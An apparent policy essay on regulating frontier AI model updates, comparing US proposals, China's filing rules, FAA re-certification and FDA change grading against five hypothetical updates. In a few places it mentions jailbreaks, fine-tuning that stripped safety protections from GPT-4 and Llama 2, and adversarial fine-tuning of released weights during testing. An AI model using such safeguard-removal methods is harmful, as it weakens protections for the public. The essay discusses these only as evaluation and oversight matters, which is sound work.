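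Anthropic and OpenAI pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a transparent statutory procedure.

The government defends its actions by arguing that the risk was urgent and the law allowed a fast response. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Defenders can also point out that the restrictions lasted only 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI, whereas S. 5616 would have allowed 90 days for a first review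 alone.

That comparison is fair for a major model launch. It is much weaker for updates, because Anthropic's 18 days involved intense daily talks with a cabinet department, and officials couldn't do that for every patch.

The argument from voluntariness is harder to sustain. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how the executive order's incentives push companies to take part even without a threat. The government helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes participation a competitive advantage, and only companies that take part can learn whether their models are covered. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after June, that a developer would decline and bet on the government not escalating. That bet looks better for a small update, because officials are less likely to hear about a retrained model than a new one, and less likely to threaten a company over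 it.

### The Senate and House proposals of late 2026

In September, some senators tried to put such powers into law. One bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model, but other senators blocked it on the floor. As with the executive order, the access period would delay a release only if the developer had to wait for it to end. In that case, the effect on updates would depend on whether each changed version started a new 45-day period. If it did, a company that retrained its model every two weeks would have three versions waiting at once, and would no longer want to release the oldest by the time the board had finished with it.

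The bipartisan negotiators' draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, and would have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported. A duty of care, which is a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, would normally apply to a company's conduct at all times, so it could cover a careless update without any definition of a new model. But courts usually enforce such a duty after someone has been hurt. Under the draft, only the power to block could prevent a release, and its effect on updates would depend on whether "model" included later versions and whether the company had to announce them.

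The negotiators did not settle these points in public. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

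In the House, the FRONTIER Act's suspension order is still the clearest power to stop a release or require a correction. Lori Trahan's November rewrite, as Lau and colleagues describe it, doesn't add a waiting period. If a future version kept the suspension power and added advance notice of substantial modifications, officials would at least know about a dangerous update before deciding whether to suspend it.

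House Democrats will have at least 259 seats in January, enough to advance their own version, but they may first have to agree on who writes it. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

### China's filing system

China already requires some AI providers to file their algorithms and report changes. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The filing procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022.

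Under those older rules, a provider files within ten working days of starting its service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If any of this information changes, the provider must amend the filing within ten working days of the change. If the provider closes the service, it must cancel the filing within 20 working days. The regulator has 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number.

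The written rules require notice after a service launches or changes, with no waiting period in either case. In practice, the regulator has developed a separate filing for generative AI, which involves testing a model's answers, and providers generally wait for it to go through before opening a service to the public. A first release therefore needs something very like approval, while the written rules still require only prompt notice of changes.

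The Chinese rule on changes requires a provider to report an update if it makes information in the filing incorrect, with no threshold for computing power or capability. The number of updates a provider must report therefore depends on how much detail the regulator demands. A brief entry for "type of algorithm" could stay accurate through years of retraining, but a detailed self-assessment might become wrong after a single round if it included test results that the new version no longer matched.

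An American law could use this method without adopting its purpose, which is much more about controlling public content than preventing cyberattacks. The developer would file a description of the model, its safeguards and its test results, and would have to correct it whenever it became inaccurate. Engineers would find that rule easier to apply than a word like "significant". But the developer would also have a reason to keep the description vague, so the regulator would need to specify what it must contain.

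### The five test updates with and without a waiting period

The table compares a plain notice rule and a 30-day waiting period, both applied to every update, with Anthropic's commitments and the written Chinese rules. The last two columns are partly inferred because neither text directly mentions most of these changes.

| Test update | Notice only | Notice and a 30-day wait | Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 | China's written filing rules |
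|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Company gives notice and releases it at once | Hole may stay open for 30 days | Company reports a significant jailbreak and shares the new safeguard | Probably nothing to file |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Officials know of it but can't stop it | Officials have time to test the model | Early access, if the gain materially advances the frontier | Amendment, if the self-assessment is no longer correct |
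| 3. Web access and code execution | Officials know of it but can't stop it | Officials have time to test the model with its tools | Early access, if the model with tools advances the frontier | Amendment, if the form of the service changes |
| 4. Publication of the weights | Officials know of it but can't stop it | Officials have time to object | No specific promise | Probably outside the rules, unless someone offers a public service |
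| 5. New system prompt | A notice for every edit | A month's delay for every edit | No promise, unless the edit changes a safeguard | Rarely anything to file |

A single waiting period for all updates is hard to defend, because a month's wait is a minor burden on a developer before it publishes weights but does real harm when it delays a jailbreak fix. A better rule would let developers release urgent fixes on the day they give notice, with government tests to follow, and keep the longest wait for changes that nobody can reverse.

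Officials would also need the power to object during the waiting period. Without it, the developer of the retrained cyber model could hear their concerns and still release the model once the 30 days ended.

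## Re-certification on the model of aircraft

A single waiting period makes a jailbreak fix wait as long as the publication of a model's weights. Under aviation law, a manufacturer can keep changing an approved aircraft design, and the type of change determines what it must prove and which edition of the safety rules applies. A 2024 proposal for AI borrows the aviation process for approving a new design but leaves out most of the process for changing one.

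### How the FAA grades a design change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a later design change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, though some special rules apply to noise. The FAA holds the certificate holder responsible for classifying changes correctly, and certain applicants may approve their own minor changes before submitting any data.

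For a major change, the applicant must submit supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety requirements, and certify that it has complied. Under eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the certificate holder can amend the original certificate or apply for a supplemental type certificate. Others can also apply for a supplemental certificate, according to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* page, so a firm that modifies another company's aircraft can get its own approval for the modification. Under eCFR's *Issue of supplemental type certificates*, an applicant who meets the requirements is "entitled" to the certificate, which leaves the FAA little room to withhold it for unrelated reasons.

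Some changes are too extensive for either route. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the company must apply for a new type certificate if the change would require "a substantially complete investigation" of compliance, so the threshold depends on how much the FAA would have to check again.

For major changes below that line, the FAA also decides whether the change is significant, which affects which edition of the rules the applicant must meet. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the product's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions used to certify the product.

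| Grade of change | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Minor | Get approval by a method the FAA accepts, possibly before submitting data |
| Major but not significant | Prove that the change and affected areas comply, with the option of using older rules |
| Major and significant | Prove compliance with the latest rules, unless this would be impractical or add little safety |
| Substantial | Apply for a new type certificate |

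The FAA introduced the stricter treatment of significant changes because manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly amending old ones. In a 1997 proposal, the FAA warned that a series of permitted changes could produce a model "substantially different from the original". The FAA's (2000) final rule applies the latest standards to significant changes as far as practicable. The FAA must now consider each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes", so a manufacturer gains little by splitting a large change into small ones.

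Safety repairs also need approval. When the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to deal with an unsafe condition, it can require the certificate holder to submit a design change. The holder must wait for approval before giving the details to operators.

### From training authorization to deployment card

*Certified Safe* (2024), which Salvador wrote as a Harvard undergraduate with funding from the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory, adapts type certification to frontier AI. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Energy Department. The agency would cover models that developers plan to train with more than 10^26 operations, counting pre-training and fine-tuning together. It could also cover models slightly below that threshold or models with unusual new features.

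Before training starts, the developer would apply for a training authorization. The application would describe the model's design and data, the computing power for each stage of training, the safety measures, the security of the data centres, and how the developer plans to offer the model. It would also include forecasts of the model's test scores at several points during training, with a range for each score.

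The regulator would compare these forecasts with actual results. If a score fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps add safeguards. In an extreme case, a board of officials and independent experts could pause training. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing ones only a third of the way through its training.

During training, the two sides would write a certification basis, which lists the requirements for release, and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them. Most requirements for an aircraft come from standing federal rules, but the FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380. If a model proved able to navigate the internet on its own, the AI regulator might add a requirement that it obey robots.txt files, which specify the parts of a website that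 automated visitors may access.

The developer would then run the compliance tests and use the results to argue that the model met each requirement. The regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests and perhaps run some of its own. If satisfied, it would issue a model deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card would list the conditions under which the developer may release the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. The instructions would require periodic capability tests, incident reports and inspections for as long as the model was in use. The regulator could fine a developer that broke the conditions, or suspend or revoke its certificate.

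### The rules on change before and after approval

*Certified Safe* would not require regular renewal of certificates, because the frontier moves so fast. The reasoning seems to be that a developer will replace a model before its certificate goes out of date. Salvador puts the usual gap between generations at one to two years. But this reasoning assumes that the certificate covers a fixed model. If the developer can keep retraining the model under the same certificate, the original tests may soon no longer describe it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, so the problem could arise quickly. The periodic capability tests would detect some of the changes, but the proposal doesn't set an interval for them.

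A developer might also need to change a model before approval because it has failed a requirement. Any fine-tuning at this stage would mean repeating "a large representative sample" of all the tests already performed. Salvador therefore advises developers to change the planned deployment instead of the model if they can. A model for trusted employees, for example, might need to meet fewer requirements on bias than one for the public. In a footnote, he adds that repeating tests may not cost much, since the main expense of some experiments is setting them up.

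After approval, a developer that planned to fine-tune the model against a newly identified threat would notify the regulator. Deployment "should not generally be paused" for such a change. Because the fine-tuning could cause harm by accident or by design, a sample of the evaluations would be run while the model stayed in use. The size of the sample would depend on how significant the change was. The proposal doesn't specify whether the regulator or the developer would run these evaluations, or set a minimum time between notice and release.

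The same fine-tuning could therefore face more testing before approval than after it, even though a mistake after approval reaches users at once. This is reasonable because delaying a fix after approval leaves people using a version with a known flaw, while before approval the public doesn't have the model and can wait. Salvador is more lenient than the aviation rules, which require approval even for a safety repair. An airline can ground an unsafe aircraft while it waits for approval, but taking a widely used model offline would cut off every customer.

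The rule's weakness is that it depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning, which the developer can describe as it likes. The second test update, for example, improves the model at both cyberattack and cyberdefence, so the developer could present it as a defence against hackers and give notice instead of seeking approval. Aviation law avoids this problem by judging a change by its effect on the aircraft, whatever the manufacturer intended. This still relies on an honest applicant, and according to Salvador, Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification of the 737 MAX.

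The proposal has no worked-out rule for a later change that makes an approved model more capable. The nearest passage would let the regulator do without a board for "small-scale changes to currently-existing models", which implies that some changes would go through the certification process from the beginning. The deployment card suggests the same, because it would authorize only the certified model. On this reading, a developer would need fresh approval for any capability upgrade, however modest, but would only have to give notice of a safety repair. Aviation has amended and supplemental certificates for the cases in between.

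### What a supplemental certificate for a model would require

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), a guide for applicants, gives a procedure that an AI regulator could adapt. The applicant first identifies the baseline, the exact design it wants to change. For an AI model, the baseline would need to be a particular weights file together with its system prompt, tools, safeguards and form of access, because a product name wouldn't be precise enough.

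The applicant then lists all the physical and functional changes and the areas they affect, including areas for which it hopes to rely on existing data. In the AI version, giving a model web access would therefore count as a change even if its weights stayed the same.

Next, the applicant proposes a classification, and the FAA decides whether it is correct. The guide includes tables that sort typical changes to airplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers into substantial, significant and not significant. An AI regulator would have few precedents for such tables at first, so it would probably have to start with broad categories and revise them as cases came in.

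For the extra cyber training, the application could borrow the forecasts from Salvador's training authorization. The developer would predict the gain in cyber skills before training and report the actual gain afterwards. It would also have to show that the existing safeguards still worked, since a filter good enough for a mediocre hacker might not be good enough for an expert one. Finally, it would need evidence that the training hadn't damaged the model's behaviour in other areas.

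The certificate would cover only a specific modification to a specific baseline model. Aviation rules similarly limit approval of a major engine change to the specific configuration, unless the applicant asks to include others and shows that the change is compatible with them. A developer therefore could not get a training method approved on a small model and then use it on a much larger one without further tests.

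The FAA's test of whether the original assumptions still hold would suit AI particularly well. A regulator might approve a model on the assumption that it can't act on other people's systems, which adding web access and code execution would invalidate. Or it might assume that the developer can monitor users and withdraw the model, which would no longer be true if the developer published the weights. But the regulator would have to write its assumptions into the certification basis, or the developer could later dispute what they were.

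Aviation's timetable would suit AI much less well. An application to change a large transport aircraft stays valid for five years, and the applicant can generally follow the rules in force when it applied. *Certified Safe* notes that nearly all benchmarks for frontier models become too easy to be useful within a few years. An AI regulator would need to make applications expire within months, or it would judge new versions by tests that every model passes.

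A company that fine-tuned another developer's published model could also seek a supplemental certificate for its own version, as outside firms that modify aircraft do. It would probably need the original developer's test records to show what had changed, but the developer might refuse to share them. The regulator would hold those records too, but might have promised to protect them as trade secrets.

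### Reusing earlier test results

The aviation system saves work by not making applicants re-examine areas that a change doesn't affect. If a company installs new seats, engineers can work out the effect on weight and evacuation, and they have no reason to test the engines again. They can tell which areas a change affects because an aircraft has separate parts and they understand how those parts interact.

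A language model has much less of this separation. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, and developers can't reliably tell from the weights which behaviours a round of training has changed. To show that an area is unaffected, the developer would usually have to test it again, which would remove most of the benefit of the exemption.

If any training run might have altered any behaviour, a literal reading of the FAA's rule on new certificates would require a "substantially complete investigation" of every retrained model, and even the jailbreak repair would need a new certificate. A legislator who copied the rule would have to specify what evidence would be enough to avoid re-certification.

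There are good reasons to worry about side effects. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safety protections from GPT-4 and Llama 2. It also cites research on the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that safety measures often cause. But the fine-tuning experiments removed protections deliberately, from models that are now old, so they don't show how often a careful repair to a current model breaks something else.

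Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is a more recent example of a side effect, though the company retrained a separate safety classifier. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, so earlier results on how often the product refused legitimate work were out of date. Tests of the underlying model's knowledge would still have been valid, as long as the company hadn't retrained that model too. A developer that makes a repair outside the model's weights can reuse more of its old results, and a regulator could reasonably review such repairs faster.

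When the weights change, the developer may not be able to rely on the old results, but it can still reuse the questions, scoring programs and agreed pass marks. It could rerun every automated test on each new version, which would often be simpler than arguing about which ones mattered. Tests that need people are expensive, such as those in which experts spend weeks trying to get past the safeguards. The regulator would have to accept a sample of these tests or rely partly on earlier results.

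A sample is good at finding widespread damage but poor at finding a single serious fault. Suppose that a model passed 200 tests before approval and that a repair has made it fail four of them. If the regulator picks 50 tests at random, the chance that it misses all four is

(150 × 149 × 148 × 147) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.31.

With 100 tests, the chance falls to about 6 percent. But if the repair has broken only one test, a sample of 50 will miss it three times out of four, and a sample of 100 will miss it half the time. That test might be the one on biological weapons. The regulator should require the tests for the worst harms after every change to the weights and use random sampling only for the rest. Salvador's "representative sample" would not necessarily include all the tests for the worst harms.

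### The five test updates under the aircraft model

The table assumes that the regulator certified the model for use on the developer's servers, without tools. In the middle column, only the treatment of the jailbreak repair comes directly from Salvador's text. The other entries there are inferences from the deployment card and the proposal's scope. The last column applies the FAA's grades to AI.

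| Test update | Salvador's scheme | With aviation's grades added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Notice, no general pause, and sample tests while the model stays in use | Approval first, unless the law exempts urgent repairs |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Probably a new training authorization and fresh approval | Supplemental certificate, with new cyber and safeguard tests and a check for side effects |
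| 3. Web access and code execution | Unclear, unless the deployment card restricts tools | Supplemental certificate, with tests of the model using its tools |
| 4. Publication of the weights | Illegal unless the card allows it | Supplemental certificate at least, with tests of what outsiders could do by fine-tuning |
| 5. New system prompt | Company edits freely, unless the card fixes part of the prompt | Minor change, unless the edit removes a safeguard on which the approval depended |

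Grading updates as aviation does would help most with the extra cyber training. Without grades, the developer would have to repeat the whole certification for an update that added about 13 percent to the model's training, and so would have a strong reason to call the update a safety repair. A supplemental certificate would focus the review on cyber skills and safeguards. The training authorization would also involve the regulator before the more capable version existed for anyone to steal or use internally.

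Web access is harder to classify because *Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model itself, not the systems that developers build around it. But its compliance tests would have to account for scaffolding, the software that developers add to a model to improve its performance. If the regulator had tested the model with a browser and a code runner, it could allow both on the original card, and developers could add them later without further approval. Tests of the bare model alone would reveal little about what it could do with those tools.

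Salvador would set separate requirements for open-source release, so publishing a certified model's weights would require new tests even if the weights had not changed. He recommends that testers consider fine-tuning the model to bring out its worst behaviour, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. A model that refused every dangerous request on the developer's servers might fail these tests after a few hours of fine-tuning. If it failed, the developer could still offer it as a hosted service under the existing certificate.

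## Graded reporting of changes on the model of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades changes to approved drugs mainly to decide whether the company must wait before selling the changed product. Major changes need approval first, moderate ones need notice, and the company can make minor ones freely and report them once a year. Under aviation law, by contrast, the grade of a design change affects how much the manufacturer must prove.

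Modern drug law dates from a disaster that began with a change to an existing medicine. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 a chemist at S.E. Massengill Co. developed a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug already widely used against strep infections. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938, Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

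### When a changed drug can go on sale

A company seeks approval for a drug through a new drug application (NDA), which covers the drug, its manufacture and its label. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the company must tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in the approved application, except variations the application already allows. It must also assess the effects of any manufacturing change before distributing a drug made with that change. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) introduced the assessment requirement to implement a 1997 law.

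The grade depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these affect safety or effectiveness. A change with "substantial potential" for harm is major, one with "moderate potential" is moderate, and one with "minimal potential" is minor. Some moderate changes require a wait, while others don't.

| Grade | When the company may sell the changed drug | Example in the regulation |
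|---|---|---|
| Major | After the FDA approves the change | A new sterilization method that may affect sterility |
| Moderate, with a wait | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | For a protein drug, equipment of a new design that leaves the process the same |
| Moderate, effective at once | As soon as the FDA receives notice | A stronger warning on the label, based on new evidence |
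| Minor | At once, with a description in the next annual report | A code stamped on an ordinary tablet |

The 30-day notice involves nearly as much paperwork as a request for approval. The company must describe the change, the studies it carried out and the data they produced. During the 30 days, the FDA can reply that information is missing or that the change needs approval after all, and the company must then hold the product back. Thirty days is a short time for this review. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe new drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962.

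The company makes the initial choice of grade, so the riskiest mistake is to treat a serious change as minor, because the FDA might then not hear of it for months. But the annual report must include the date of the change, a full description and the test data, so a company that misjudges a change leaves a record of its mistake.

Two other drug rules would be useful in an AI law. Changes to a drug count as major if there are significant questions about the integrity of the data behind its approval. An AI regulator could likewise bar a developer that had concealed test results from using the lighter reporting grades. Under eCFR's *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application*, only the company that holds a drug's approval may file a request to change the drug, and it need only supply the information that supports the change. If an AI law copied the restriction on who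 may file, a firm that fine-tuned another company's published model would have to seek its own approval. Aviation rules, by contrast, let outsiders get a supplemental certificate for modifying someone else's aircraft.

### How two institutes apply the FDA's methods to AI

The fuller proposal is *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and acknowledges that many of them may strongly favour the FDA's approach. Its main example is the FDA's oversight of the riskiest medical software, so it doesn't use the grades for drug changes. Under the proposal, a foundation model (a general-purpose model, which includes frontier models) would need a regulator's approval before its developer made it widely available. It would then need other agencies' approval for use in high-risk fields such as health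 care.

In the initial risk assessment, developers would document and share the modifications they plan or foresee, an idea borrowed from the change plans that medical device makers submit before approval. A "substantial modification" outside that list should trigger extra safety checks, such as an outside audit or red-teaming of the new capabilities. The institute does not define "substantial" or specify whether the developer must wait for the checks to finish or get the regulator's consent afterwards. If a legislator copied the recommendation unchanged, a developer could release the update before the checks were finished. The institute expects some companies to cheat, noting that aviation firms have under-reported changes to avoid costs such as retraining.

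The institute's paper covers monitoring in much more detail. Developers would report incidents and near misses, users would have an easy way to complain, and an AI ombudsman might collect reports of harm. The regulator could inspect a company's offices and demand evidence. These measures could expose a bad update that the developer had never reported as a change. They would probably work best for models on the developer's own servers, where, as the institute notes, the provider can usually correct a problem itself. The regulator would need to review data more often than the FDA, which does so every six to 12 months for high-risk devices, because a developer that updated its model every fortnight would release about 13 versions in six months.

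The institute would also require developers, and companies that build on their models, to restrict, suspend or retire a model after harmful effects, misuse or security failures. It wants standard criteria for these decisions, which are essential because people misuse almost any popular model to some extent. But it lists as an open question whether an FDA-style recall is feasible for a foundation model. It also doesn't discuss restoring an earlier version, which would often be enough after a bad update and would disrupt customers far less than retiring the model.

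*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, neither endorses nor rejects a new AI agency. It finds that the FDA is most powerful before a drug goes on sale, because the company needs approval to earn anything from it. Once the drug is on sale, the institute sees a "significant drop" in the agency's ability to act, even though it can monitor the market and recall products. This is a reason for caution about the lighter grades, because a rule that lets a developer release an update before answering questions about it relies on the regulator's weaker powers.

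The institute contrasts a drug, which is "a fixed object", with AI systems, which vary and are updated often. It therefore wants regulators to monitor AI more actively, but thinks that how to do this effectively "needs more deliberation". It also warns that AI systems would be harder to recall than drugs because their components are difficult to trace to their source. Its executive summary proposes no rule for sorting individual updates.

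The two institutes disagree about where approval would work best. AI Now thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications, because nobody can test a foundation model in advance for every possible use. Financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to approve the model as well, because a fault in it can spread to every product built on it. Updates strengthen the case for reviewing the model. If only applications needed approval, retraining one model could change hundreds of approved products at once, and regulators would have to re-examine them all or trust that nothing important had changed.

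### Grading the five test updates

The drug test needs different criteria before it can apply to a model. Dangerous capabilities, the strength of the safeguards, and the developer's ability to monitor and withdraw the model could replace purity and potency. The table grades each update by its potential to make these worse.

| Test update | Grade | Nearest drug rule | When the company may release it |
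|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Moderate, effective at once | Stronger warning on the label | When the regulator receives notice and test results |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Major | Change with a substantial potential for harm | After approval |
| 3. Web access and code execution | Major | New packaging that controls delivery to the patient | After approval |
| 4. Publication of the weights | Major, or a new application | New dosage form or route into the body | After approval |
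| 5. New system prompt | Minor, unless it changes a safeguard | Editorial change to the label | At once, with a later report |

The extra cyber training is major because its purpose is to increase an ability that criminals could use. Under the drug test, the grade would depend on what the change might do, however small the change. A round of training with little expected effect on dangerous skills could go into the 30-day grade. If defenders urgently needed the stronger model to find flaws in their own systems, the developer could ask for a faster review, as drug companies can for public health reasons.

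Adding web access or code execution could count as a major change even though it leaves the model's weights the same. The FDA treats a packaging change as major if the packaging controls the drug delivered to a patient, even when the drug itself is the same. Tools similarly determine what a model can do to the outside world. Once the regulator had approved a model with a browser and a code runner, adding a second search engine might require only 30 days' notice, and adding a calculator could go in the periodic report.

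Publishing a model's weights can't go into either moderate grade, because both let the company start distribution before the regulator has approved the change and rely on an order to stop if the decision is unfavourable. Such an order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. There is even a case for requiring a new application. For one type of drug application, the same active ingredient in a new dosage form, or taken by a new route, counts as a different drug, and the company cannot get it approved as a change to the existing one.

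Most edits to the system prompt would be minor, but an annual report would be too slow for them. A company that edited its prompt every three days would report about 120 edits at once, some of them a year old. A running log that officials could read at any time would be more useful and no harder to keep.

Drug labeling rules also suggest grading changes to the safeguards in a prompt by whether they strengthen or weaken them. A drug company can strengthen a warning at once if it has enough evidence, but it generally needs approval to weaken one. An AI developer could likewise give notice and, the same day, add an instruction to refuse certain questions about pathogens, but it would need approval to delete that instruction.

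### Releasing a safety patch before the review

A drug company that strengthens a warning must ask the FDA for approval, but it can start using the new label when the FDA receives the request. The FDA continues its review while the drug is on sale. The same rule applies to tighter tests or manufacturing controls that give more assurance of quality. If the FDA later rejects a manufacturing change, it can order the company to stop distributing drugs made that way.

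For the jailbreak repair, the developer would send the regulator a notice describing the jailbreak, the repair and the test results, and release the new version the same day. The notice should also list every other change in the release, just as drug companies must list every change in a filing. Otherwise a developer could bundle an unreported capability upgrade with an urgent repair.

The law would also have to define which repairs qualify. A standard based on the developer's purpose, like Salvador's, would be easy to abuse. The drug rules give specific examples, such as adding a warning or deleting a false claim that the drug works. An AI law could limit immediate release to changes that block a larger share of dangerous requests, add monitoring or narrow access. It could also require tests showing that the model's dangerous capabilities had not increased. A model given the extra cyber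 training would fail those tests even if the developer called the training defensive.

A patch would need checking afterwards because it may stop the reported jailbreak but not close variants of it. Even a patch that blocks 99 percent of attempts may not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

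Retraining a model to fix a jailbreak can also weaken unrelated safeguards. An FDA official can read a new drug warning and see that it is stronger than the old one, but nobody can tell from reading a model's weights whether its safeguards are stronger. The regulator should therefore repeat the tests for the worst harms soon after the release of any repair that changes the weights.

Finally, a patch may make the model less useful. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, for example, flagged harmless coding requests more often. The drug grades cover effectiveness as well as safety, and AI Now argues that regulators should evaluate the two together for AI. A patch that stopped security staff from examining their own code could leave their systems less safe, even if it blocked every known jailbreak.

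A drug company whose manufacturing change is rejected can usually go back to its old process, but a developer whose patch is rejected would reopen the jailbreak by restoring the old model. The regulator's order would therefore need to specify what customers could use in the meantime, such as the old model behind a strict filter or the patched one with fewer functions.

Provisional release is in one respect safer for a hosted model than for a drug, because the developer can replace the model on its own servers for every customer at once. In 1937, the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve a poisonous sulfanilamide elixir.

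### Whether a model is enough like a drug

One objection is that AI updates often differ in kind from changes to approved drugs. An approved drug has a fixed composition, so its maker mostly changes the factory, the packaging or the label, and tries to show that the medicine is as good as before. An AI developer often updates a model so that it will do something new. If retraining is like changing the active ingredient, every retrained model is a different drug and needs a new application, and the grades would apply only to changes outside the weights, such as those to prompts, tools and filters.

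A defender of the drug model can reply that the grades depend on what a change might do, whatever the product. The FDA has had three routes for reporting manufacturing changes since 1985, which it justified by saying that some changes have more potential than others to affect safety or effectiveness. That reasoning would apply just as well to software. Drug regulation also covers new uses, since a company generally needs approval to add one to the label even if the pill is identical. And sulfanilamide shows that a change can be lethal even when the active ingredient stays the same.

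The reply justifies having grades, but they are still hard to assign. Chemists have a good idea of how a new sterilization method might contaminate a drug, so the FDA can classify the change as major before anyone tests it. A developer may not know the potential effect of a new round of training until it has tested the resulting model. An AI regulator would be wise to start by requiring at least a notice with test results for every change to the weights, then move some kinds of change to a lighter grade as evidence accumulates. The FDA can lower the grade for a kind of change through guidance, and it can also accept lighter reporting for changes that follow a test plan it has approved.

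Under graded reporting, regulators also tend to judge changes one at a time. The FDA clears some medical devices because they resemble earlier ones, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites reviews that found "predicate creep", in which successive generations of devices drift away from the use the agency originally approved. A model could drift in the same way through a long series of 30-day notices, even if each notice was accurate. As with other materiality tests, the regulator would need to grade the total difference from the last version it fully approved.

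## Classes of change approved in advance

Under graded reporting, as used for drugs, someone has to classify each change when it comes up. Makers of medical devices can instead get some changes approved in advance. While the FDA is reviewing a new device, the maker can describe the changes it expects to make later and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts this predetermined change control plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again.

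### The statute and the three parts of a plan

Congress authorized these plans in December 2022. Under the statute, a change that would normally need a new filing doesn't need one if it is "consistent with" an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to report if the device doesn't work as intended.

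FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts. The guidance isn't binding. The 2025 edition, now current, recommends the same three.

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the company expects to make it, and whether staff or software will carry it out. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Retraining on more data of the same kind can qualify, and so can a limited new input such as the patient's age.
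- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the release procedure. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.
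- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

The FDA must actively approve the plan along with the device. If the FDA and the company can't agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it and the FDA may authorize the device alone. Changing the plan later, including its pass marks, generally requires a new submission.

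### One device from plan to update

IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed a second version under a change control plan. The second version combines the original model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version.

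The company had to show that the second version still met the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The protocol also required evidence that neither figure had fallen by ten percentage points or more.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The second version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the first, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains are too small to show that the second version is better. But the plan required only evidence that it wasn't much worse, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Company staff co-wrote the study, so this is largely the maker's own account.

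It isn't clear which plan covered the update. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues date the plan to the device's original authorization, but an FDA database entry shows that the agency cleared "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on November 7, 2025, 130 days after receiving the application. The clearance letter confirms that the agency reviewed a plan then. A review that long would be hard to justify for every update, but a company that makes several updates under one plan goes through it only once.

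### When a change falls outside the plan

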